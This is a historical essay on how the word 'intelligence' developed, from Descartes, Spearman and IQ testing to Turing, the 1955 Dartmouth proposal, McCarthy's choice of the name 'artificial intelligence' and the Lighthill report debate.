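# How the word "intelligence" came to define AI for the public, and why it stuck

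## What did "intelligence" mean before it was applied to computers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a research field and now also of the software it produces. Four researchers coined the term in 1955 for a summer project. The word "intelligence" was already old, and psychologists had spent the previous half century turning it into something they could measure.

The word "intelligence", the human trait and the branch of computing are separate things. The word has changed meaning several times. The trait is whatever makes some people better than others at reasoning, learning and understanding, and psychologists still disagree about whether it is one thing. The field is a collection of methods, laboratories and products that would work the same way under another name. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, if we proved that people differ in a single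 general ability, we would still learn nothing about whether a program has that ability.

Most people now encounter AI through large language models (LLMs), the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train the program on very large amounts of text. At each step, an algorithm slightly adjusts billions of the program's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To produce an answer, the program picks a token based on the probabilities it computes, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Further training, on human ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, turns a program that continues any text into one that answers questions and writes software. One can describe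 all this without the word "intelligence", and whether the word adds something true depends on what it means.

### From intellect to a matter of degree

The Latin *intelligentia* comes from *intellegere*, to understand. Medieval scholastic philosophers wrote more often of *intellectus*, the soul's power to grasp general truths rather than particular sights and sounds. For Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, *intelligentia* properly meant the act of using that power. He also noted that books translated from Arabic called angels "intelligences". Neither use referred to a measurable quantity.

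According to Zipory's *Intelligence*, a short history of the concept, the English word had no distinct meaning before the nineteenth century and was usually a synonym for intellect. Writers treated intellect as unique to human beings because they considered humans the only creatures that were both spiritual and biological.

The French philosopher René Descartes turned that difference into a test, although his word was "reason". He wrote in 1637 that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but that there were two ways to tell a machine in human shape from a person. First, the machine could not arrange words in varied ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, which even the dullest human beings can do. It might still utter words that suited the occasion, such as a cry of pain when someone touched it in a certain spot.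 Second, it might do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others, because each of its actions needs its own special arrangement of parts, whereas reason is "a universal instrument".

Descartes separately held that the rational soul could not arise from matter at all, but his two tests rest on a weaker claim, an estimate of how much variety a mechanism can hold. He called it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes, for one machine to have enough arrangements for every event of life. Better machinery could in principle prove that estimate wrong.

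Descartes did not rank people by their reason. In *Discourse on method*, he granted that some people have a quicker wit or a fuller memory than others, and wished he had more of both himself. But he thought reason was what separated people from beasts, and he preferred to believe that every person has it whole.

The idea that intelligence comes in degrees arrived with evolutionary theory. In 1882 the biologist George Romanes published *Animal Intelligence*, the first systematic scientific use of the term. According to Zipory, Romanes avoided "reasoning" because it suggested an ability that a creature either has or lacks. "Intelligence" allowed for degrees, which suited Romanes, a follower of Darwin who wanted to place animal and human minds on one continuous scale. People could then be placed at different points on that scale too, and the question shifted from how a person comes to understand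 something, which philosophers had asked, to how much better one person understands than another.

Skull measurers averaged skull measurements for each racial group, ranked the averages, and treated the result as a ranking of mental ability. Zipory points out that they didn't need to define intelligence, because they had already decided which groups belonged at the top and bottom.

### Galton's families and Binet's schoolchildren

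Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Darwin, looked for ability in people's careers instead of their skulls. For *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he compiled a list of about 1,000 eminent British men from 300 families, including judges, statesmen, military commanders and scientists, according to Sabers en acció's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science*. He concluded that they owed their eminence to inherited mental ability. A list of eminent families can't establish this, because it doesn't separate inherited ability from the money, schooling and introductions that a judge's son also got from his family. Galton's use of "genius" in the title suggests that "intelligence" was not yet the obvious word.

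The first modern intelligence test began in 1904, when the French Ministry of Education asked the psychologist Alfred Binet for a way to identify children who needed special teaching. Binet had measured skulls and had also been developing mental tests for over a decade, as Crump (2021) notes in *Intelligence Testing*. In 1905, he and his student Théodore Simon published their scale, a set of short, varied tasks. It led to the idea of mental age, by which a child who can do what a typical eight-year-old can do has a mental age of eight, regardless of their actual age.

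Cave (2020) stresses in *The Problem with Intelligence* that Binet designed his test to find children who were far behind, not to rank everyone else finely. That seems right about the test, though the motives around it were mixed. Zipory describes a lively discussion in the French press about the harm that slow pupils might do to the majority.

### How Spearman arrived at a single factor

Binet's scale combined many different tasks without a stated reason for adding up the results. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had published a reason the year before. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared schoolchildren's marks, their teachers' impressions of them and their ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones, lights or weights.

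Suppose a class takes four tests, and the table gives the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such connection.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Memory | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.35 |
| Pitch | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | – |

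Every correlation is positive, so pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. The correlations also shrink steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this regularity a hierarchy, and took it as a sign that the tests all drew on a common source in different amounts.

He then had a formula to check whether the source really was common. Split the tests into two pairs, vocabulary with arithmetic and memory with pitch. The four correlations that run between the pairs (0.63, 0.45, 0.56 and 0.40) average 0.51. Within the pairs the correlations are 0.72 and 0.35. Spearman divided the average between the groups by the square root of the product of the correlations within them:

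0.51 ÷ √(0.72 × 0.35) ≈ 1.02

The division corrects for each test being only a rough measure of what its pair has in common. A result near 1 means that vocabulary and arithmetic have the same thing in common as memory and pitch.

The invented table is so neat because each correlation in it is the product of two numbers, one for each test. The numbers are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for memory and 0.5 for pitch, so the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each number is that test's correlation with the common factor, and its square is the share of the differences between pupils' scores on that test that the factor accounts for, 81% for vocabulary and 25% for pitch. Psychologists call the factor general intelligence, or *g*.

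Spearman's real figures were close to this pattern. At a preparatory school, the correlations ranged from 0.83, between classics and French, down to 0.40, between music and telling tones apart. When he applied the formula to twelve pairs of groups of measurements, the results averaged 1.00. He estimated that general intelligence correlated at 0.99 with classics but only 0.44 with judging weights. He also tested the formula on target shooting. A man and a woman fired at the same numbered bands, and both missed often. From the misses alone, the formula correctly gave a correlation of 1 between the bands they had aimed at.

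But the samples were small (24 children in the main village experiment and 33 boys at the preparatory school), and the corrections were large. Some corrected correlations came out slightly above 1, the maximum for a true correlation. Spearman knew the result needed far more evidence. He wrote of a common function "(or group of Functions)" and left aside what it consisted of.

That reservation turned out to matter, because in 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same hierarchy can appear without a single factor, provided that each test draws on a large random sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. The correlations therefore establish a pattern in scores but not its cause. The pattern has held up well. The *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), a journal's centenary look at Spearman's paper, claims a wide consensus that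 mental abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. The interpretation is less settled. Serpico (2018) argues that general intelligence is not a natural kind, meaning a division that exists in the mind independently of how researchers sort their data.

### One number for each person

The German psychologist William Stern supplied the arithmetic that made scores easy to compare. Stern divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old with a mental age of twelve thus has an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 120. A six-year-old and a fourteen-year-old could now stand on the same scale, which mental age alone did not allow. (For adults the division makes little sense, because mental age stops rising, and later tests compare people with others of their own age instead.)

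Terman's revised and enlarged version of Binet's test, the Stanford-Binet, appeared in 1916. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham of Princeton, used the results in a 1923 book that ranked "Nordic" Americans highest in intelligence and Black Americans lowest, with southern and central Europeans in between. Brigham later admitted that the whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. By then he had also created the SAT, the American college entrance test.

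In *The Culture of Intelligence* (2008), the historian John Carson describes how the idea of mental ability changed over two centuries. What had been a general faculty of the mind came to be seen as an attribute of individuals, and people began to speak of a single "intelligence" rather than of talents. The idea also grew from modest to great cultural importance, especially in the United States, where officials and employers used it to place recruits, choose a child's schooling, hire workers and admit immigrants.

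By 1950, an American who called somebody intelligent was placing that person on a single scale, which had the standing of a scientific measurement. People also still thought of intelligence in the older sense, as what set human beings apart from everything else. The two ideas were hard to reconcile. Descartes believed that reason is whole in every person and absent everywhere else, so in his view a machine either has it or does not, and saying that it does is an enormous claim. But if intelligence comes in degrees, one can ask how much of it a chimpanzee or a calculating machine has, and an engineer can claim that a machine has a little of it without claiming that it has all of it.

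### Whom the ranking served

Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the ranking was political from the start. He calls intelligence a "thick" concept, which in philosophy means one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. His history begins with Plato, who made the then-radical proposal that a philosopher should rule the ideal state. Plato's pupil Aristotle used mental aptitude to defend the existing order, holding that those who possess reason should rule and those who lack it are slaves by nature. In Cave's account, other grounds for power, such as birth and divine right, mattered more for most of the next two thousand years. The argument returned in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Republicans wanted a "natural aristocracy" of talent to replace the hereditary one, and European empires needed a justification for conquest.

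Colonial writers justified conquest by the supposed mental inferiority of the conquered. If a people could not reason well enough to govern itself, colonizers could present taking its land as a duty. Cave cites the Victorian cleric Frederic Farrar, who, as the historian Michael Adas reads him, excused even the extermination of the Tasmanians on the ground that such peoples had added nothing to knowledge or the arts. Europeans also treated the technology they used for conquest as proof of their intellect.

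Eugenicists applied the same logic at home. Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", thought that the poor were poor because they were less able, and that they should therefore have fewer children. Eugenicists took up intelligence tests as their main tool for deciding who was fit to reproduce. Terman, a leading member of the American movement, predicted that testing would reveal large racial differences. Cave adds that Brigham's book helped bring about the stricter American immigration laws that later kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe.

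None of this refutes Spearman's correlations, and Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence. Nor does he ask anyone to give up the word. He argues more narrowly that it rose to common use as part of eugenicist and colonial thinking. That is well documented for the people he names, but it seems too strong as an account of everyone who spread the word. Romanes wanted a word for animals, and Binet's ministry wanted to sort schoolchildren. Kurt Danziger (1997), a historian of psychology, gives these other origins more weight. In *Nombrar la mente*, the Spanish translation of the opening chapter of *Naming the Mind*, he traces the modern category to evolutionary biology and universal schooling.

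Carson supplies a useful comparison. Carson (2007), in *The measure of merit*, found that Americans gradually embraced IQ while the French, who had invented the test, went on preferring the judgment of experts. So the test did not by itself produce a society that ranked people by number. American institutions wanted such a number and the French ones mostly did not. (Cave relies on Carson for much of his own history, so where the two agree they should not count as independent witnesses.)

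More fundamentally, Danziger objects to reading "intelligence" back into the past. He argues that older authors did not organise their thinking around the category, and that historians who credit them with theories of it are projecting a modern division of the mind. Cave partly anticipates this objection by counting an older term as related only if it refers to higher mental faculties and allows for degrees. The long history from Plato and Aristotle is then a history of related ideas, which is reasonable to write, but the history of the word itself is much shorter.

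Danziger also does not accept the psychologists' old reply that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, because it identifies what the term refers to but not what it means. The tests may measure something real for which "intelligence" is the wrong name. Danziger came to the problem while teaching in Indonesia, where he tried to plan a joint seminar with a colleague who taught a local psychology with Hindu roots. They gave up because they could not agree on topics, and intelligence was among those the colleague did not recognise as a subject. Danziger also cites 1974 research in Uganda on a local word that dictionaries translated as "intelligence". The people who used the word associated it with slowness, whereas American test makers had by then made speed fundamental to the score.

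## Who put the word "intelligence" on the field, and why?

Two mathematicians did the most to bring the word "intelligence" into computing, though both had other words to choose from. Alan Turing applied it to machines in England in the 1940s, and John McCarthy, an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, put it in the name of a research project in 1955.

| Name in use around 1950 | Who used it | Subject it suggested |
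|---|---|---|
| Giant brain, electronic brain | Newspapers and popular books | The computer as an artificial organ |
| Thinking machine | Popular writers, and sometimes Turing | A machine that does what minds do |
| Cybernetics | Norbert Wiener | Control and communication in animals and machines |
| Automata studies | Claude Shannon | The mathematics of abstract machines |
| Complex information processing (from the mid-1950s) | Allen Newell and Herbert Simon | Programs that solve problems |
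| Intelligent machinery | Alan Turing | Machines that people would credit with intelligence |

The popular names drew complaints early. In November 1946 the physicist and computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* of London to object to "electronic brain", because computers could do only what their operators instructed them to.

Wiener's word, "cybernetics", covered much more than computers. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that similar loops of measuring and correcting governed animals as well as machines. "Automata" was narrower and drier. In mathematics, an automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a set of states by fixed rules as it reads its input, and mathematicians can study automata without asking whether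 they think.

### Turing's use of the word

In 1948 Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. An Oxford dictionary of the period also applied the word "machine" to a person who acts from habit or obedience to a rule, "without intelligence", so the title must have struck some readers as a contradiction. Turing thought the idea of intelligence was "emotional rather than mathematical". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) points out that Turing expected at that stage that building the machines would have some effect on his opponents.

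Two years later, Turing (1950) kept the word in the title of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* but opened with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would turn it into a question for a Gallup poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced it with a game.

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, who sit apart and are known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Saying that she is the woman doesn't help her, because the man can say the same. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. If interrogators pick the wrong player in 30 of every 100 games against a man, a machine that fools them in 30 of every 100 does as well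 as the man.

Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man instead of a woman. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Guessing would give 50%, so he was predicting a machine that would fool people fairly often, though a careful questioner could still usually catch it.

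Turing refused to let the common usage of 1950 decide whether machines could think, but he also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Robin Gandy, his former student and friend, later said that Turing wrote the paper less as deep philosophy than as "propaganda", and remembered Turing giggling as he read passages aloud.

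Turing's choice of conversation for the game goes back indirectly to Descartes. Turing had preferred chess as a test since at least 1946, and his 1948 report describes an imitation game based on it. But in the autumn of 1949 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess at a seminar in Manchester, arguing that a machine can play any game whose rules someone can specify. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, another opponent, had argued in a lecture that speech separates human intelligence from the animal kind, and had cited Descartes on parrots, which repeat only what people teach them. Turing marked that passage in his copy. Gonçalves concludes that Turing moved to conversation as a concession to both men. This is an inference, but a good one, and it would explain why the game so closely resembles Descartes's first test. Descartes had argued that no machine could manage varied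 conversation, and Turing accepted this as the test but disagreed that machines could never pass it.

It is unclear whether the American field took its name from Turing. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had founded information theory, visited him in Manchester in October 1950 and cited the new paper in 1953. That year Shannon and McCarthy invited Turing to contribute to a book. He declined because he was working on the mathematics of biological growth, but said he expected "to get back to cybernetics very shortly". Turing had written of "intelligent machinery", but he was willing to use Wiener's word for the same interest. He died in 1954, before anyone proposed the Dartmouth project.

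### The book with the modest title

McCarthy and Shannon got to know each other at Bell Laboratories in the summer of 1952 and later set out to collect papers. In the preface to the collection, they discussed "the Turing definition of thinking", which they liked because it dealt with what a machine does and avoided metaphysical notions such as consciousness. But they noted that a machine could in principle meet the definition by looking up its replies in a sufficiently large dictionary of stored answers. Both men had therefore thought about the difference between behaving intelligently and being intelligent before either signed a proposal with "intelligence" in its title.

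The book came out in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. McCarthy wrote from memory in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon wanted a modest title so as not to seem arrogant, and that "any phrase suggesting machine intelligence was out". He found many of the papers "pedestrian". In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he explained that he had hoped for papers on artificial intelligence, but only one or two contributors sent them. Several others took the title literally and "wrote just about automatons". He added that he had no right to complain, since one of those papers, by the logician Stephen Kleene, became famous.

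### The proposal of 1955

McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 at IBM as the guest of Nathaniel Rochester, who ran its information research department and had helped design the IBM 701 computer. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of McCarthy (2024), the two persuaded Shannon and Marvin Minsky to join a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth the next summer, and McCarthy took the lead in writing the proposal. Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine to simulate how nerve cells learn.

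McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a typescript dated 31 August. Their starting conjecture was that people could in principle describe every part of learning, and "any other feature of intelligence", precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. The four proposers thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer.

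The document breaks the work into seven topics:

1. *Automatic computers.* The speed and memory of existing machines might be too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
2. *Programming a computer to use a language.* Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture.
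3. *Neuron nets.* How could one arrange a set of idealised nerve cells so that they form concepts?
4. *The size of a calculation.* If a machine can check any proposed answer to a problem, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer, but this is hopelessly slow. To say what a better method is, one needs a measure of how complex a calculation is.
5. *Self-improvement.* A truly intelligent machine would probably work on improving itself.
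6. *Abstractions.* Someone should classify the kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. *Randomness and creativity.* Creative thinking may differ from competent but unimaginative thinking by some injected randomness, under the guidance of intuition.

None of the topics concerns intelligence tests, and "any other feature of intelligence" suggests a set of abilities more than Spearman's single factor. The list is much closer to what older writers meant by intellect. The four proposers never defined intelligence. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) notes that they did define the problem, by appeal to how people talk, as producing machine behaviour that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Minsky gave a similar formula in a 2013 interview when asked about Turing's test, and the paper treats this as a material link between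 the two definitions. The formulas are similar, but a remark made 58 years later is weak evidence of what the four had in mind. The preface to *Automata Studies* is a better reason to think that Turing's test had influenced at least two of them.

A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous dictionary might satisfy this definition, since a person who gave the same replies would seem intelligent. But it would not support the conjecture, which requires a precise account of how learning or reasoning works. The proposal therefore used one name for both producing behaviour that people would call intelligent and finding out what intelligence consists of.

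McCarthy and Shannon had already approached the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes two officers there as sceptical. The mathematician Warren Weaver had collaborated with Shannon on information theory. Robert Morison directed biological and medical research, and he pushed the applicants to widen the range of participants. The proposal asked for $13,500, and the foundation granted $7,500. The workshop ran in the summer of 1956, but several invited people never came and most of the others stayed only briefly. McCarthy later wrote that "there was no real joint work".

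### Earlier uses of the phrase

The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the Dartmouth proposal as its first citation for "artificial intelligence". Liberman (2023), in *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, found much earlier uses of the phrase, none of them about machines. A 1792 book on the Greek mathematician Euclid mentions a kind of problem that "requires no artificial intelligence". Here "artificial" has its old sense of skilful, and the phrase means something like expert understanding. By 1889, in a book on the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, "artificial" had come to suggest something unnatural or tricky. A 1907 attack on the aristocracy uses the phrase at least eight times to mean a sort of unnatural cunning.

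A reader of Liberman's article pointed to a use of the phrase four years before the proposal, in a 1951 story by E. Hamilton in the magazine *Startling Stories*. In it, a giant metal robot has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". The meaning is recognisably modern, although the phrase describes something the robot has, not a branch of research.

McCarthy never claimed to be sure that he had made the phrase up. In 1987 he vaguely recalled seeing or hearing it before, and in 2007 he said he had "never been able to track it down". Nothing connects him to Hamilton's story. Liberman observes that the proposal uses the phrase without quotation marks or any other sign that it is new, so either people were already saying it or its authors thought the meaning was obvious. Both words were common, and more than one person could easily have put them together. As far as anyone has found, McCarthy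 was the first to make them the name of a field.

### Three explanations for the choice

McCarthy gave his reasons many years later, and some of his errors of memory can be checked. He remembered asking the foundation for $15,000. He also traced his interest in the subject to a 1948 symposium on the brain and behaviour, where he thought people had discussed making computers behave intelligently, but when he looked up the proceedings he found "no hint of it". In the 1987 note he warned that he had consulted no documents and that the job needed a historian. His later statements are evidence, but they need support from the papers of 1955 and 1956.

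Some people think the name was chosen to raise money, and the linguist Emily Bender holds that AI has always been a marketing term. The best evidence for this view comes from McCarthy himself. In June 1973 he took part in a televised debate in London about the mathematician James Lighthill's report criticising the field. The University of Edinburgh's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) has the recording. McCarthy said he had invented the term when he and his colleagues were trying to get money for a summer study. But in the same answer he mentioned the disappointing papers on automata and said he had wanted the new name to state the real goal.

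The foundation's reaction doesn't suggest that the word helped much. According to *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017), the foundation understood the subject as a "new field of mathematical models", a description without "intelligence" in it, and thought it "difficult to grasp". The National Research Council credits Shannon's reputation with getting McCarthy a hearing at all. If so, the most influential applicant was Shannon, who had kept machine intelligence out of the book's title and seems to have regarded the phrase as a risk.

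McCarthy thought the name helped later, at MIT. In his 1987 account, he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who headed an electronics laboratory there, that they wanted to start work on artificial intelligence, and Wiesner received them "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare". The 2007 interview gives a more ordinary explanation of the same meeting. They ran into Wiesner in a corridor and asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch. Wiesner offered six graduate students as well, because he had committed to supporting six and did not know what to do with them. Both accounts could be true, but in the second, Wiesner had a reason to help almost regardless of what the project was called.

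Another explanation is that McCarthy wanted to separate his project from cybernetics. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reports that the term was "allegedly a political choice" to stand out from neighbouring fields. McCarthy confirmed part of this in a book review in the late 1980s. He wrote that one of his reasons was to escape association with cybernetics, because he thought its focus on analogue feedback (control by continuously varying quantities such as voltages) was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

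The documents support the claim that McCarthy was avoiding Wiener better than the claim that he was avoiding cybernetics. The main text of the proposal mentions neither. In September 1956 McCarthy circulated a list of 47 people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem". Wiener is not on it, although he worked at MIT and more than half a dozen of the people listed had addresses there. His absence proves little by itself, but it is what one would expect if McCarthy was avoiding him.

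The organizers welcomed cyberneticians other than Wiener. The proposal cites the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose mathematical model of nerve cells was central to cybernetics, and makes neuron nets one of its seven topics. Ray Solomonoff, who stayed for the whole workshop, listed McCulloch among those who came, along with Ross Ashby, who published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that year, and Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener during the war. In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Kline (2011) draws on unpublished archives about the conference's origins and calls the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI complex. That seems fair, since the project avoided Wiener's term "cybernetics" but invited several of his colleagues.

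The remaining explanation is that the name stated a scientific hypothesis. This explanation has the best evidence from the time, because the conjecture is in the proposal's second sentence. McCarthy's correspondence with the foundation also fits it. In May 1956 he wrote to Morison that the group would concentrate on how to program a calculator to form concepts and generalisations, which describes a research problem and would have done little to promote the field. He still defended the field in these terms years later. *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for the London debate, defines artificial intelligence as "the study of intellectual mechanisms", apart from their applications and how humans or animals realise them.

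By 2007 McCarthy was making a stronger claim. When his interviewer spoke of using computers to imitate intelligence, he objected to "imitate" and preferred "making computers be intelligent". He saw intelligence as the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. In their 1955 proposal, he and his colleagues had written only that a machine could "simulate" intelligence and behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. McCarthy may have held the later view all along, but the proposal doesn't state it.

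Newell, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, and Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, believed as firmly as McCarthy that programs could reproduce human reasoning, but they called their work "complex information processing", not "artificial intelligence". The University of Sydney (2024) lists them with Shannon among those who preferred another name. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. By McCarthy's account, "Minsky and I had theories", while only Newell and Simon and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, brought results from working programs to Dartmouth.

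Unlike the rival terms, "intelligence" declared how far the research was supposed to go. Someone could study automata or process complex information without trying to build a machine that thinks. McCarthy wrote that after the papers on automata he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast", meaning to commit himself publicly with no way of backing down. He had said much the same in London in 1973, fourteen years before he wrote the note. The titles of the two projects support his account, since the book that Shannon wanted to keep modest has "automata" on its cover and the proposal McCarthy led has "intelligence". He probably most wanted to reach other researchers, who had misunderstood him the first time. He needed a grant to bring them together, so the word appeared in a funding application.

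The choice was less deliberate than this account may suggest. In the 2007 interview, McCarthy said only that "I had to call it something". He did regard the naming as one of the workshop's main achievements, given how little else came directly out of it. Newell and Simon kept using their own term for some years. In 1987 McCarthy remarked that the organisations that resisted the name longest "also didn't contribute much to the subject". That is hard to accept if he meant to include Newell and Simon, who had arrived at Dartmouth with a working program.

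## How did the name survive its rivals and the field's failures?

For more than a decade after Dartmouth, Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing" or "simulation of cognitive processes" to "artificial intelligence." In a footnote in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) disclaimed responsibility for the term and guessed that someone had coined it at MIT, although he had attended the Dartmouth workshop, which had the term in its title. The footnote probably dates from the first edition of 1969, since Simon made only small changes to that chapter afterwards.

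Simon objected to "artificial" rather than "intelligence". His dictionary's synonyms for it included "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up". But "simulation" was no better, because the same dictionary defined "simulate" as to counterfeit or pretend. He decided that "artificial intelligence" was here to stay and that ridding it of those connotations might be easier than doing without it. Eventually, he thought, the phrase would become so ordinary that critics would stop exploiting it.

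Even Simon came to accept the name "artificial intelligence". The keywords for Newell and Simon's (1976) published lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, included it but not "complex information processing". Simon later used the phrase in the title of a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*. This time he had to explain the word "intelligence", because of its military sense.

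### Laboratories, conferences and textbooks

By the time Simon gave in, institutions were already using the phrase in their names. McCarthy started an artificial intelligence project at Stanford in 1963, and MIT's group became a separate laboratory in 1970. The first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in 1969, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* began in 1970, and American researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 1979. Textbooks by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (1971) and Patrick Winston of MIT (1977) also had the phrase in their titles.

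The name "artificial intelligence" had rivals throughout. The best-known early collection of papers, published in 1963, was titled *Computers and Thought*, and the leading British group, at Edinburgh, worked on "machine intelligence".

Much of the American funding was military. The MIT laboratory named the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) among its sponsors in its 1971 *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*. By 1984 the armed services had their own programmes. In a panel discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Ron Ohlander of DARPA said that the Army was supporting an AI laboratory at a university, the Navy had set one up at its own research laboratory, and the Air Force was putting together a consortium of universities. A researcher who stopped using the phrase "artificial intelligence" then would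 have had a harder time explaining which of these budgets the work belonged to.

### Lighthill's case against a single field

The first serious attack on the name was that it did not refer to one thing. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outsider's opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill spent about two months on the job and reported in July 1972. The council published the report the next year with several responses.

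In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting or translate. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system. Category B, building robots, was the "bridge" between them. His unusual definition of "robot" covered any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing useful work, including programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

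Lighthill accepted that automation (A) and the study of the nervous system (C) were worthwhile. But automation had more in common with control engineering, and the study of the nervous system with psychology and neurobiology, than they had with each other. The case for a single field therefore depended on the bridge between them, which he judged to have failed.

His main evidence was that general methods did not work. Programs succeeded when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow problem, and otherwise ran into what he called the combinatorial explosion. For example, there are about 3.6 million orders in which to visit ten towns, but more than two billion billion for twenty, so a program that tries every order gains very little from a faster computer. Chess programs had reached the standard of a good club player, but Lighthill credited the people who had worked out how they should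 score a position. In his view the intelligence was human, and the machine contributed speed and reliability.

Lighthill expected the field to split over the next 25 years. Each kind of research would draw closer to its own area of application, and these links would "rupture the always fragile unity of the general concept". If he was right, there would soon be little reason to keep the name, though he did not ask anyone to give it up.

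In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of representing information and solving problems for its own sake. Chess, he argued, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If so, some facts about problem-solving belong to neither engineering nor neurobiology, and experiments with chess programs can uncover them. In his earlier *Outline of Debate Presentation*, he had compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient, and asked whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants.

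McCarthy also disputed particular examples. Experiments had shown that chess programs usually lost because they failed to examine the right line of play, not because they misjudged the positions they reached. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy answered that it worked because radio signals gave the plane's exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. He said a system would need AI to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from the roads and avoid the cows on it.

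I think McCarthy wins on the definition, because Lighthill's three categories leave out a coherent question. But he conceded a good deal about whether people in the field were working on that question, and his criticisms were close to Lighthill's. He wrote that too many of them programmed a computer to do something new and then reported only that it had done it, without explaining how. Nobody had written a comprehensive review of the field either, most likely because the field was confused about what its approaches and achievements were.

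In *What is science for?*, the historian of science Agar (2020) explains the report through Lighthill's career. Agar argues that Lighthill had always believed the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems, and that the council gave the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. If this is right, Lighthill was likely to judge category B unfavorably before he looked at any robots, because he had defined it as work without a practical use. Agar also traces the report's map of the field to Donald Michie, the leader of the Edinburgh research and one of the report's fiercest critics, who had drawn a similar one for an earlier survey. Michie's map showed automation and studies of the nervous system as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

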